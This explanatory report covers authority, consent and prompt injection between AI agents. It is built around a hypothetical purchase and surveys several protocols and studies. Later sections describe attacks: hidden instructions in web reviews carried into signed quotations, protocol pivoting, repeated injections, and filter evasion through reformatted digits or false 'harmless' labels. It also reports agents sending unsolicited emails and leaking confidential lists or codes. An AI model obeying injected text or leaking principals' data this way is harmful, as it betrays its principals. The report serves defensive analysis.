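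Binding the token to a key prevents this, as it does for a copied credential. The issuer puts the agent's public key, or a hash of it, in the token, and the agent proves with each request that it holds the matching private key. King and colleagues require such proof in every authentication between agents. The two grants above have this binding built in, since each names its holder's key.

The protection depends on what the agent signs. With DPoP, one of the methods King and colleagues list, the agent signs the web address and the type of request but not the content. A relay could pass on a genuine proof but change an order for 4,000 bearings to 40,000. The agent therefore also has to sign the content of the order, which it can do with HTTP Message Signatures, another standard on their list.

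Key binding doesn't help if an intruder takes over the machine that holds the private key. The intruder can then sign requests as the agent until somebody withdraws the agent's authority.

### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical purchase to illustrate the problem of withdrawing authority. A company looking for server hardware authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Meanwhile, the buyer realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access management system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, and the buyer can only turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

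The immediate remedy is for the agent to recheck its authority before it commits. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this at every privileged action, particularly after a delay or a handover. But a seller can't see whether a stranger's agent has rechecked, so the seller needs its own way to verify the agent's authority.

With an online check, the seller asks the issuer whether the grant is still valid when an order arrives, so it would have learned about the correction at once. However, every order then depends on the issuer's server, and the issuer sees when and where the buyer's agent trades. The seller also needs a rule for when the server doesn't respond. King and colleagues suggest refusing the credential when the stakes are high, and accepting it and checking later when the risk is lower. They also allow sellers to store the answers for a few minutes, or for an hour in low-risk settings,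 though a stored answer can be out of date.

The alternative is to issue tokens that soon expire. If a token lasted 10 minutes, the correction would have taken effect within 10 minutes, long before the deal closed, but the agent would need 144 renewals a day. A token that lasts a day needs only one renewal a day, but the agent can keep using the old limit for up to a day.

King and colleagues advise renewing a credential when 50 to 75 per cent of its lifetime has passed. For a 10-minute token, that means renewing every 5 to 7.5 minutes, or 192 to 288 times a day. They also advise tolerating clocks that are up to five minutes apart, so some sellers would accept the token for 15 minutes. A server can easily handle a thousand agents at 288 renewals a day, which is about three requests a second. The bigger problem is that if the server is down for more than a few minutes, every agent stops.

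Short token lifetimes help only if the issuer looks up the current limit at each renewal and the seller asks for a current token before accepting the order. If the issuer renews the token automatically without checking the limit, the agent gets a new token with the same $20,000 limit every 10 minutes.

The two methods work well together. The manufacturer could let its agent collect quotes with a token that lasts a day, because a wrongly requested quote does little harm, and have suppliers make an online check before accepting an order. King and colleagues similarly rely on expiry for routine changes but require a way to revoke credentials in an emergency.

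Reid and colleagues warn that a sub-agent can keep running after its owner shuts down the agent that started it. If the manufacturer revokes the purchasing agent's grant on Tuesday, a sub-agent's grant that expires on Wednesday will still look valid until then. The supplier therefore has to check whether any grant in the chain has been revoked, including the first.

### Two proposals and their evidence

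King and colleagues, who work at Lancaster University, the BBC and Huawei, propose a gateway at the edge of each organisation. The gateway would authenticate the agents on both sides, check the chain of delegation and enforce the owner's rules. They concede that an intruder who takes over a gateway could bypass those rules. Their draft sets requirements but leaves much of the design open, including the exact form of the delegation chain, and it reports no implementation or test. It is an individual submission with no standing as a standard, and the March version expired on 16 September 2026.

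*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a more detailed design. A registry signs an identity card for each agent. The card contains the agent's public key and the upper limit on its permissions, and identifies its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. An attacker who steals the operator's login can't pass off different code as the developer's, because the registry checks the developer's signature and the code separately.

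Permissions narrow at each step. The developer declares a maximum, the operator chooses part of it, and the registry refuses to sign anything larger. An agent can create a card for a sub-agent, but that card cannot grant permissions the agent lacks or outlast the agent's own card. If the registry revokes the first card, every card below it becomes invalid too. This would close the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday in the bearings example if the supplier consults the registry.

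The design fits less well when the agents have different owners. InterSAGE limits a session to the permissions both agents hold, and the responding agent's own policy can narrow it further. This makes sense for two agents that both read files, but it is unclear what permissions would remain between a buyer that may place orders and a seller that may issue quotes. Sub-agents must also belong to the same organisation as the agent that creates them, so the purchasing agent could not delegate customs paperwork to an outside broker's agent this way.

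The whole scheme also depends on the registry. Zou and colleagues compare it to a certificate authority and accept that a compromise would be catastrophic. Whoever ran a single registry for all agents would have much of the power of a central operator, since they could decide which agents to admit and revoke any of them. If there were several registries, the manufacturer and the supplier might use different ones. The registries would then need rules for trusting each other, which Zou and colleagues leave to future work.

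Nobody has yet tested whether InterSAGE works as intended. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and defer formal proofs, speed measurements and trial attacks to later publications. They claim that no other architecture combines all of InterSAGE's protections, but this claim rests on their own comparison with more than 50 other efforts.

The tests seem to matter partly because an eavesdropper can compute the two agents' shared secret, which they derive from random numbers and signatures that they have just sent each other. Encryption in transit would keep out most eavesdroppers, but not a relay that decrypts both connections.

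### The confused deputy

An agent can have valid authority and still use it for the wrong party. Norm Hardy called this the "confused deputy" problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

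In the bearings example, the sub-agent can't place orders, but it can write to the purchasing agent, which can. Suppose the sub-agent reports that a $9,500 order is approved and ready to place. If the purchasing agent treats the report as an instruction, it signs the order with its own key. The supplier finds a valid signature, a current grant and an amount below the limit. It has no way to detect that the manufacturer never wanted the order.

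Any program can make this mistake, but Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. The remedy is to require whoever requests an action to prove its own authority for it. If the sub-agent asked the purchasing agent to place an order, ordinary software around the purchasing agent would check the sub-agent's grant, find that it covers only quotes, and refuse. King and colleagues similarly want every agent in a chain to remain visible, so that a supplier can refuse a request that started with a party that had no right to make it.

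This works only when the request comes from someone whose authority the software can check. A malicious instruction in a technical drawing has no grant attached, and an agent that follows it acts within its own permissions. Zou and colleagues exclude such misuse from InterSAGE's scope because they consider it a failure of the model, not the protocol.

### What a delegation chain reveals

The records that prove an agent's authority also contain information about its principal. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of what the person delegated could reveal all of this to the airline, which learns little from a visit to its website. She particularly worries that services could use such records to link a person's activities in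 different parts of life.

A company's grants can also reveal information it would rather keep private. When the sub-agent asks for a quote, it presents both grants, and the first one contains the $10,000 limit and the Friday deadline. The supplier then knows how much the manufacturer is prepared to spend before quoting a price. The relay knows this too, unless the agents encrypt the exchange end to end.

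One reply to the objection is to put less into each record. The manufacturer could issue a separate grant, without an amount, for requesting quotes, and have its agent show the $10,000 grant only when it places an order. King and colleagues recommend including only the details a transaction needs. They also suggest using a different pseudonym with each counterparty where a pseudonym is enough, so that two suppliers can't tell from the identifiers that they share a customer.

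Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that could let an agent prove it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. The purchasing agent could likewise prove that an order is within its limit without revealing the limit. InterSAGE doesn't support this yet, so the responding agent sees all the details on the other agent's card. Zou and colleagues name selective disclosure as future work.

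Secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) proposed an IETF session because accountability is already difficult when agents act across several organisations. Secrecy and accountability also conflict in the framework by King and colleagues, which requires agents to pass the original principal's identity down the chain but only recommends against disclosing it unnecessarily.

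A pseudonym could satisfy both rules if an issuer keeps a record of the real name and reveals it only in a dispute. The manufacturer would have to trust the issuer to keep the name secret, and the supplier would have to trust the issuer to reveal it if an invoice goes unpaid. The supplier may not need a name to give a quote, but to deliver 4,000 bearings it needs an address and someone to bill, so the manufacturer can hide its identity only until it places the order.

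## Who may contact an agent, and how is consent given and withdrawn?

A valid grant from the manufacturer allows the purchasing agent to ask for a price, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to read the request. The purchasing agent also needs contact consent, which is the recipient's permission for a given sender to message it, with any limits on purpose and time. The word "consent" can refer to three separate decisions: whether a stranger may send a first message, whether the conversation may continue for a stated purpose, and what each side may keep or pass on afterwards.

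The supplier's managers should decide who may start a conversation with its sales agent, and ordinary software should apply their rule. The agent's model is poorly suited to this because it would have to read a message before deciding whether to accept it, and a hostile message may influence that decision.

Once the supplier has accepted the manufacturer, the sales agent can make routine decisions within its principal's limits. It could allow ten more messages about delivery dates without asking anyone. If the purchasing agent starts asking about the supplier's other customers, a person at the supplier should decide whether to allow this new purpose.

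Permission to keep or pass on information should come from the principal that disclosed it. The supplier decides whether the manufacturer may show the supplier's price to a rival, and the manufacturer decides whether the supplier may keep its drawings. An agent may be stricter than its principal but never more permissive, because no one can take information back once it has been shared.

Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* shows why an agent's own judgement isn't enough. An agent named Gaskell wrote unasked to a reporter about a networking event. It refused to tell the reporter which other journalists it had contacted, saying that media lists were confidential, but when the reporter asked for its raw logs, it handed over the names and some of the emails. Software that kept the logs out of outgoing messages would have protected the list however the reporter asked for it.

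### Forty emails in a week

In August and September 2026, people began to report emails from senders that described themselves as AI agents. Many came from iLands, a platform that opened on 27 July, where users create agents that sell services and can spend their earnings on computing. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted about 40 such emails in a week. Most of them asked for a donation or offered paid work. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that its writer got half a dozen in two days.

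Nobody has verified what these senders said about themselves. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes two of the emails. In one, the sender claimed to be an autonomous copy of the model Claude with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, but a person could have written it. The founder of iLands said the company's review found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails to Sebo, but this is the company's own account.

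Some of the emails were relevant to their recipients. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes one signed "Christopher" that named the competitors of his publishing tool, criticised the tool's positioning and offered to write him a memo. He argues that such a message is still uninvited, and that its relevance makes the problem worse because a plausible argument takes longer to reject than a generic pitch. He also discusses an email to the philosopher Toby Ord whose sender, a self-described AI journalist, said that a human reviewed its publication decisions. Kgomo points out that this doesn't mean a human had approved the email.

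Christopher's email ended with "no is a complete answer". Even if the sender meant it, refusing Christopher wouldn't stop the next iLands agent from writing. If 40 agents each write once and each respect a refusal, the recipient still has to refuse 40 times. Recipients therefore need a way to withdraw consent for a whole platform or principal at once. iLands added an unsubscribe link only after the complaints, and Koebler confirms that it can cover all the platform's emails. The founder said the company was still reviewing controls to stop several agents from writing to the same person.

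A person can delete most unwanted emails after reading the subject line. If a supplier's sales agent answers every request, its model has to process the whole text and perhaps look up stock. If each request takes five model calls at two cents each, 10,000 unwanted requests a month cost the supplier $1,000, and the senders may have spent far less. A cheaper model could filter the requests first, but it would also have to read them.

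Reading a message is also a security risk. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in June 2025. A malicious email could extract sensitive data from the material Copilot was working with, without the user clicking on anything.

### A request before the first message

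An agent can avoid much of this by requiring a short contact request before it accepts any message. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Wire Protocol* (2026), a draft dated 21 April, calls its version KNOCK. In the bearings example it would work as follows:

1. The purchasing agent sends a knock through the relay. It contains both agents' identifiers, the time and a signed statement of intent. The intent names an action, such as requesting a quotation, and adds a short description, the capabilities the task requires and a minimum trust score.
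2. The supplier's policy software makes four checks. The sender's identifier must be registered and active, its trust score must reach the minimum, it must hold the required capabilities, and the supplier's policy must allow the action.
3. If a check fails, the supplier can send a signed refusal with a reason, such as insufficient trust.
4. If all four succeed, the supplier sends a signed acceptance with conditions. Microsoft's example allows 100 messages within an hour and lists the permitted actions.
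5. The agents then agree on encryption keys and start to exchange messages that the relay can't read.

The supplier can run all four checks without a language model, so it can reject an unknown sender before any model reads what the sender wrote. However, the description is free text, and a hostile sender can put an instruction in it. The specification doesn't tell recipients to keep the description away from the model, so the supplier has to do that itself.

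The draft has other gaps. The sender fills in the minimum trust score, and a swindler can write zero, so the supplier needs its own threshold. The signature covers the intent but apparently not the recipient or the time, so a dishonest relay could resend an old knock or deliver it to another company. The relay couldn't complete the key exchange without the purchasing agent's private key, but the supplier would have accepted a request that nobody had made. Signing the whole knock would prevent this.

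The relay can read the knock, or initial contact request, because the agent sends it before the key exchange. The purchasing agent should therefore describe its purpose as "quotation for standard parts" and give the quantity only in the encrypted conversation.

Once the supplier accepts, it has to enforce its own conditions. In Microsoft's sample code, the sender's software checks the message count and the session's age before each message, but a dishonest sender can remove that check. The receiver's check uses only the two identifiers and a hash of the content, so it can't detect whether the twentieth message is still about bearings. The supplier's software therefore has to count messages, track the session's age and compare each requested action with the permitted ones. After the hour ends, the purchasing agent would have to ask for consent again.

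The protocol has no message for blocking a sender or withdrawing an acceptance. The supplier can discard the manufacturer's messages and refuse its later knocks, but the relay gets no notice of the block and keeps delivering them. The purchasing agent may not get notice either and may wait for a quotation that never comes. Blocking one identifier gives weak protection because the sender can generate a new key and register again. Blocking a verified domain or company protects the supplier better.

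When a supplier's agent refuses a buyer's message, a reasonable compromise is to identify faults in the buyer's credentials, such as an expired registration, without revealing the supplier's thresholds. A genuine buyer needs to know what to fix, but Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, advises against giving detailed reasons for a rejection because an attacker can use them to work out the recipient's rules.

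### Lists, introductions and consent records

KNOCK checks strangers but doesn't determine which of them the policy should let in. The simplest policy is an allow-list of approved senders. An introduction lets a common contact, such as the steel mill that knows both firms, propose a sender who isn't on the list. Two messaging systems built for people offer further models. XMTP, a network that people often use with cryptocurrency wallets, records each contact as allowed, denied or unknown. In XMPP, an open chat standard that grew out of the 1999 Jabber project, recipients approve or decline subscription requests.

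| Method | How a stranger gets in | How permission ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The recipient adds the sender in advance | The recipient deletes the entry | Shuts out every buyer the recipient hasn't heard of |
| Introduction | A common contact vouches for the sender | The recipient removes the sender, or stops accepting that contact's introductions | Favours firms with connections |
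| XMTP consent record | The message arrives with the sender marked as unknown | The recipient marks the sender as denied | The message still reaches the recipient's software |
| XMPP subscription | The sender asks and the recipient approves | Either side cancels | Covers who can see that a user is online, not who can send messages |

XMTP's "unknown" state suits people because an app can put strangers' messages in a separate folder until the user has time to look. An agent gets the same benefit only if software checks the consent record before the model sees the message. XMPP attaches consent to subscriptions rather than messages, so a user who declines a stranger's subscription request may still receive that stranger's messages unless the server or a separate blocking rule stops them.

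An introduction isn't consent either, so even if the steel mill vouches for the manufacturer, the supplier still has to decide whether that is enough. The manufacturer should also check that the introduction leads to the real supplier. Chapman requires an agent that follows an invitation to confirm that the key it fetches belongs to the identity in the invitation, which guards against a substituted key.

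Permissions in all four systems normally last until someone removes them. XMTP Labs, the company behind XMTP, has considered trust that expires automatically. For example, an agent could give a contractor's agent access to a narrow set of data for three weeks. The company presents this only as an idea and admits that it does not yet have a good answer for how an agent can know which others to trust.

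### Contact policies with a central provider

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a more complete design, *SAGA*, but it relies on a central service called the Provider. Each user registers with the Provider under a verified identity, then registers each agent along with a contact policy. The policy is a list of rules, each with a pattern for matching agents and a budget. For example, the supplier could admit any purchasing agent at the manufacturer's domain with a budget of 10. A budget of −1 blocks the sender. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. An agent that matches no rule can't make contact.

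When the purchasing agent wants to reach the sales agent, the Provider checks the supplier's policy and reduces the budget by one. It then sends the purchasing agent the sales agent's address and a one-time key that the supplier uploaded earlier. The two agents use that key and the purchasing agent's long-term key to derive a shared secret. The sales agent uses this secret to encrypt a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. Later messages go directly between the agents with the token attached. If each token allows 50 requests, a budget of 10 limits the purchasing agent to 500 requests until the supplier renews the budget.

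Syros and colleagues tested the system against eight kinds of hostile agent. It rejected seven, including one that presented another agent's token. The eighth held a valid token and could misuse it until it expired. They report that the system added 0.165 seconds to a scheduling task that took about 51 seconds. Blocking a sender stops the Provider from issuing it more keys, but later messages don't pass through the Provider, so the supplier's own software has to refuse a token that is still valid.

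The original design assumes that the Provider follows the rules. Laws and colleagues examined what happens when an intruder controls part of the Provider. It can then register users without checking who they are, give a hostile agent extra keys, or confirm that it has stored a new block and then discard it. One remedy is to run copies of the Provider that must agree on each decision, but this cut throughput for the most common requests to about 1 per cent of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95 per cent of throughput, and having the owners' agents send test requests kept about 85 per cent, but both methods detect misconduct rather than prevent it.

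Without a Provider, the owners have to divide its work. The supplier can run a gateway that stores its contact policy, counts requests, and issues keys and tokens. The gateway must stay online even when the sales agent is offline, and it must withstand strangers' traffic on its own. Domains and issuers can supply verified company names. The Provider's limit of one account per verified person, which makes it difficult for a blocked owner to return under another name, is the hardest part to replace. The test requests are easier to keep, because the supplier can block one of its own identities, send a request from it through the relay, and check whether the request gets through.

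### A price with a purpose and an expiry date

Neither KNOCK nor SAGA controls what the manufacturer does with the quotation. Chapman's draft of 1 August 2026 addresses this with a signed envelope called a Governed Object. The draft is an individual proposal for an A2A extension, not a standard. The envelope travels inside a session encrypted with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard for end-to-end encryption in pairs and groups. This hides the price from the relay, but not the endpoints, message size or timing.

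The supplier puts the quotation in the envelope, states a purpose and can add an expiry time. Before the purchasing agent may act on the contents, its software has to make six checks in order:

1. The envelope has the right structure.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The signer is also the member of the encrypted session that sent the envelope.
4. The envelope hasn't expired.
5. The software hasn't accepted the same envelope before.
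6. The stated purpose is one that the manufacturer accepts in this context.

In a group, the third check prevents one member from resending another's signed quotation as if its author had sent it. For the sixth check, the manufacturer must write its own list of accepted purposes, not take it from the message. Chapman requires separate confirmation for a payment, even if the purpose is accepted.

A sender can set an envelope's expiry as a number of seconds, a date, or both. The first implementation always used the date if there was one, so a correctly signed envelope with a lifetime of one hour and a date years away stayed valid until that date. Tests written from the specification exposed the error, and the implementation now uses whichever time is earlier.

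The rules also forbid the manufacturer to use the price for another purpose or keep it past its expiry, unless the law requires it. The cryptography does not enforce these limits, because the purchasing agent has to decrypt the quotation to compare it and can then copy the price into a message to a rival supplier. The price may also remain in the agent's memory or in its model provider's logs after the envelope expires.

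Chapman accepts this limitation and argues that the signed record lets the supplier attribute a breach that would otherwise be undetectable. That is only partly true, because somebody still has to notice the copy, and if five buyers received the same price, the copy doesn't show which of them leaked it. The signature on the envelope is the supplier's own, so it proves what limit the supplier set but not that the manufacturer agreed to it. An Agent Card that declares support for the extension is some evidence of a general promise to follow the rules. For firmer evidence, the supplier should ask the manufacturer's agent to sign the terms before sending it the price.

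Even a signed promise is sometimes not enough to get someone's consent. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that an iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, for data on possibly fraudulent papers. The agent said it wouldn't share the data, but Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he didn't know where it would end up. A signed envelope would have recorded his conditions, but he still wouldn't have known where the data would end up.

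### The cost of closed doors

An agent that accepts messages only from known senders avoids most of these problems. This is probably the right default for a private person's assistant, which may have access to its owner's email and bank account and gains little from hearing from strangers. A supplier has more to lose by refusing messages from strangers. If 10,000 requests cost $1,000 to process and 10 of them come from new customers who bring in $500 profit each, the supplier is $4,000 better off for reading them all. In that case, the danger of hostile instructions is a better reason to refuse strangers than the cost of the model calls.

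Closed defaults also protect established firms from competition, because a new manufacturer isn't on anyone's list and may have no common contact to introduce it. Being honest about what it is may not help an agent get access either. The self-described Claude instance that wrote to Schneier complained that websites treated it the same whether or not it declared itself to be an AI. It said it never reached an identity check because human-verification tests, the poor reputation of its network address and the age of its account had already shut it out. Nobody has verified these claims. But if declared and undeclared agents are both refused, an honest one has little reason to keep declaring itself.

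The supplier could instead accept a form from any stranger with a verified domain. The form would have fixed fields for part number, quantity and delivery date, and ordinary software would answer it from a price list. It would have no free text, so nothing a stranger wrote would reach the sales agent's model. After getting a price, a new buyer could ask for a conversation. A buyer with an unusual request would still need an introduction or a human contact.

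The narrow route can still attract too many requests. Mint reported that by 25 September iLands was displaying a count of more than 81,000 active agents. If 1% of them each sent the supplier one form, it would receive about 810 forms, even with a limit of one message per sender. The supplier would therefore need limits or charges that apply to strangers as a group.

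## Why is a message from a verified sender still unsafe to obey?

Suppose the purchasing agent receives the supplier's quotation with a valid signature, and the two firms have compared the signing key by phone. The manufacturer knows whose key signed the text, but not why the sender wrote it or where the sender got it.

A verified sender may still be hostile, and a well-worded Agent Card may be enough to attract customers. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) wrote 106 requests to book plane tickets and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for each by reading the cards. The models chose a description with a positive tone over a negative one of similar length about 98 per cent of the time.

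An honest sender may also have lost control of its server or domain. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the vendor Ox Security checked 5,095 hostnames of MCP servers and found that over 2 per cent no longer led to a working server. Some of these hostnames were for sale, and anyone who bought one could answer every agent that still had the old address in its settings.

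A bad message is harder to detect when the supplier is honest and its key is safe, but its agent repeats text from someone else.

### How an instruction loses its origin

Say the sales agent looks up a bearing's delivery time on a distributor's website. A stranger has posted a product review there with text that software reads but people don't see. According to that text, buyers must send their current price agreement to a certain address before anyone can confirm delivery.

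| Step | What happens | Apparent source of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sales agent's web tool fetches the page | The distributor's website |
| 2 | The model reads the page together with the supplier's instructions and the manufacturer's request | The website, but only in the supplier's logs |
| 3 | The model writes the quotation and includes the demand as a condition of sale | The supplier |
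| 4 | The supplier's software signs the quotation | The supplier, now with cryptographic proof |
| 5 | The purchasing agent verifies the signature, reads the condition and sends the price agreement | The supplier |

The true origin disappears in step 3, when the model restates the stranger's demand in its own words. The signature in step 4 then makes the demand more convincing. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) explains that there may be no obvious sign of such an attack, because each agent does what its developers built it to do.

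An honest distributor can also pass on malicious instructions. WebMCP lets websites offer functions to agents in a browser. In its WebMCP guidance, Google's Chrome team warns that even a trusted tool can return malicious instructions if its output includes reviews, comments or forum posts, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*.

The supplier could attach a list of the outside pages its model had read before writing the quotation. But a model combines everything it reads, so the software can't identify which sentences came from the review. The software would have to mark the whole quotation as possibly influenced by a stranger, and if the sales agent consults the web for most quotations, most would be marked. The manufacturer can't add the list because the only record of the page is on the supplier's machines. Reid and colleagues warn of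 failures like this, which arise between agents and which no single organisation's controls can cover.

### Injection in trials

Qiao and colleagues also tested injection between agents that communicate over A2A, using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. A root agent passed requests on to sub-agents, one of which held a secret key and had been told not to reveal it. The attack failed in all five runs when the researchers asked the root agent to have the sub-agent ignore confidentiality, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated the request up to 15 times.

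A low success rate per attempt is enough to explain both results. If each attempt succeeds 6 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is

1 − 0.94^15 ≈ 0.60

and five single attempts would all fail about 73 per cent of the time. The repeats probably weren't independent, since the model may have been able to see the earlier ones. But an attacker who can keep writing doesn't need an attack that usually works.

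Another sub-agent could read files but had been told to leave sensitive ones alone. When plainly asked to open a file of a type that often holds passwords, it did so in two of five runs. When the request falsely described the file as harmless, it opened the file in all five. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that the false description made the sub-agent more likely to comply. If it was going to open the file in seven of the ten runs regardless of the description, all five runs with the false description would be among those seven by chance one time in twelve.

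MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, is much larger but tests injection through tools, not through other agents. It used 45 real MCP servers and ran 1,312 test cases on 20 agents, with malicious instructions placed in tool descriptions. According to *The Model Context Problem*, the attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against the most vulnerable model, o1-mini, and more capable models were more susceptible because they followed instructions better. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current ones would fail.

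Attackers also use this method outside the laboratory. Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22 per cent of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained injected instructions or poisoned tool descriptions. Among flagged "skills", which are packages of instructions for agents, 44 per cent directed agents to send data out. Both percentages cover only components that already looked suspicious, and Ox sells protection.

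### From one protocol to another

In October 2026, several outlets reported that instructions could cross from one agent protocol to another. The reports trace back to Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who calls this pattern "protocol pivoting". *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Mohiuddin, 2026) describes how it works. An agent reads material containing an injected instruction, which causes it to use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task as much as it trusts the first agent. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

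In the bearings example, the purchasing agent would read the false condition in the quotation and fetch the price agreement from a company database over MCP. It would then use A2A to ask the manufacturer's logistics agent to send the file. The logistics agent might refuse such a request from an unknown agent, but the purchasing agent belongs to the same company.

The flaws that organisations have fixed are narrower than this. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server accepts a web address from an agent and contacts it without checking which machine it leads to. Anyone who can influence the agent can then make the server send requests to machines inside the organisation's network.

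The most serious case, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and a guard against domain names that lead to a public machine when the software checks them but to an internal one when it connects. At JPMorgan Chase, one tool in a documentation server checked addresses against an approved list, but another fetched from any address. Mohiuddin says the bank has fixed this and that Weaviate, a database company, has restricted the addresses its Google module can contact. France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed the same type of flaw. He says five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings. In September, the security company Rapid7 fixed a flaw rated 2.7.

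Mohiuddin's May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, presents the pattern as a new class of attack because the designers of each protocol assumed that it would operate alone. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec disagrees and considers the pattern essentially a form of prompt injection, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

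The fixes don't show that Mohiuddin is right that this is a new class of vulnerability. As he predicted in May, unrelated teams made the same mistake, but an attacker can exploit a carelessly built MCP server without involving A2A. Infobae presents the cases as one agent deceiving another, whereas the fixes Stanciuc describes concern how a single server handles addresses. In his June draft, Mohiuddin says he tested his scanner on purpose-built servers and leaves validation on production systems to future work.

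Vervier seems right about the mechanism, since the attack begins when a model treats text as an order. Mohiuddin's term is still useful to testers, because a team that tests the MCP server and the A2A server separately may find that each handles authorised requests correctly, and miss that the logistics agent never checks who wanted the file sent. Each handover needs its own authority check, as in the confused deputy problem.

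### Answering as a form of obedience

An agent can also do harm by answering a question. On 19 September 2026, a user of the personal agent Instinct posted that he had asked his agent to get his sister's Netflix code from her agent. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, uses the post to show that nobody has settled how privacy should work between agents. The post implies that the request succeeded but doesn't mention whether the sister had agreed.

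This example required no injection. The sister's agent presumably had access to the code for her own convenience, and the request came from a relative's agent. In the bearings example, the supplier's agent could ask what the manufacturer pays its current supplier. An experienced buyer would recognise this as bargaining, but an agent that tries to be helpful may answer.

An agent can refuse the obvious question and still leak the answer. The publicist's agent protected its media list but handed over the logs that contained it. In a trial by Qiao and colleagues, one agent in a group chat held a secret. The attacks mostly failed, as the agent revealed the secret only once and the other two agents didn't repeat it. Qiao and colleagues ran each test only three to five times, again with Llama 3 8B.

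Agents may also disclose more than anyone asked for. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to book a holiday. The user's agent reads the whole calendar, including medical appointments, and gives the booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. The paper's untested proposal is to ask the user to approve each disclosure by type of data, purpose and recipient, and to limit calendar access to the free dates.

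Hylak doubts that fixed access rules can solve the problem. His roommate's agent should be able to ask whether he recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. His agent needs the same list of orders to answer either question, so a rule that opens or closes the list can't allow the first and block the second. He expects security to move into the model, through classifiers and agents that understand social conventions.

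Chrome's guidance, by contrast, warns that the probabilistic nature of language models makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". This is a strong reason to protect a password or a price agreement with a fixed rule, because the owner can name the few recipients who should get it. Hylak's argument is more convincing for the many minor facts about a person that nobody could list in advance, where an occasional embarrassing answer may be tolerable.

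### Wording, filters and repeated attempts

The easiest defence is to treat another agent's message as data. The receiving owner's software marks where the message begins and ends, and the agent's standing instructions tell it not to follow orders inside those marks. But the model still reads the message, so the defence depends on the model applying that rule.

Qiao and colleagues tested how much such instructions help. An agent summarised a web page containing a hidden order to behave differently, for example to imitate a duck, or to take on a new role such as sports analyst. They ran each combination 50 times and recorded how often the attack succeeded:

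| Standing instruction | New behaviour | New role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| What the agent must not do | 100% | 94% |
| The same, with a set response step | 4% | 0% |
| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |

The prohibitions alone made almost no difference, while adding a response step nearly stopped the attack. But even zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of almost 6 per cent, and the attacker in this trial didn't change its text after failing.

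Filters do badly against an attacker who words requests to get around them. In one trial, the agent held the code 1234, and a filter discarded every reply that contained those digits in a row. The researchers asked for the agent's previous instructions with a comma after each digit, and the code got through in all five runs. In another trial, a classifier recognised a crude attempt to have the agent read a protected file. But when the request was politer and falsely called the contents harmless, the classifier rated it safe, and the agent read the file in four of five runs.

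These defences still have some value because they stop careless attackers and require few resources. But each makes attacks less likely to succeed without limiting what an attacker can achieve, and filters also block some genuine messages.

### Limits in ordinary software

A fixed message format, like the form that a supplier can offer to strangers, also works for quotations. It would have no field for the false condition about the price agreement. An attacker who adapts can change the values in the fields but can't add an instruction. The values can still be false, so the format doesn't protect the manufacturer against a delivery date that the supplier never intends to meet.

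The form limits what the supplier can propose. It may have no field for suggesting a cheaper bearing with a different seal, for example. One compromise is to have a model without tools or private data read the free text and fill in the form, so that the purchasing agent sees only the completed form. A hostile message could still make the reading model enter a wrong price, but its text couldn't reach the agent that can place orders. The manufacturer pays for an extra model call on each message and still loses whatever the form can't express.

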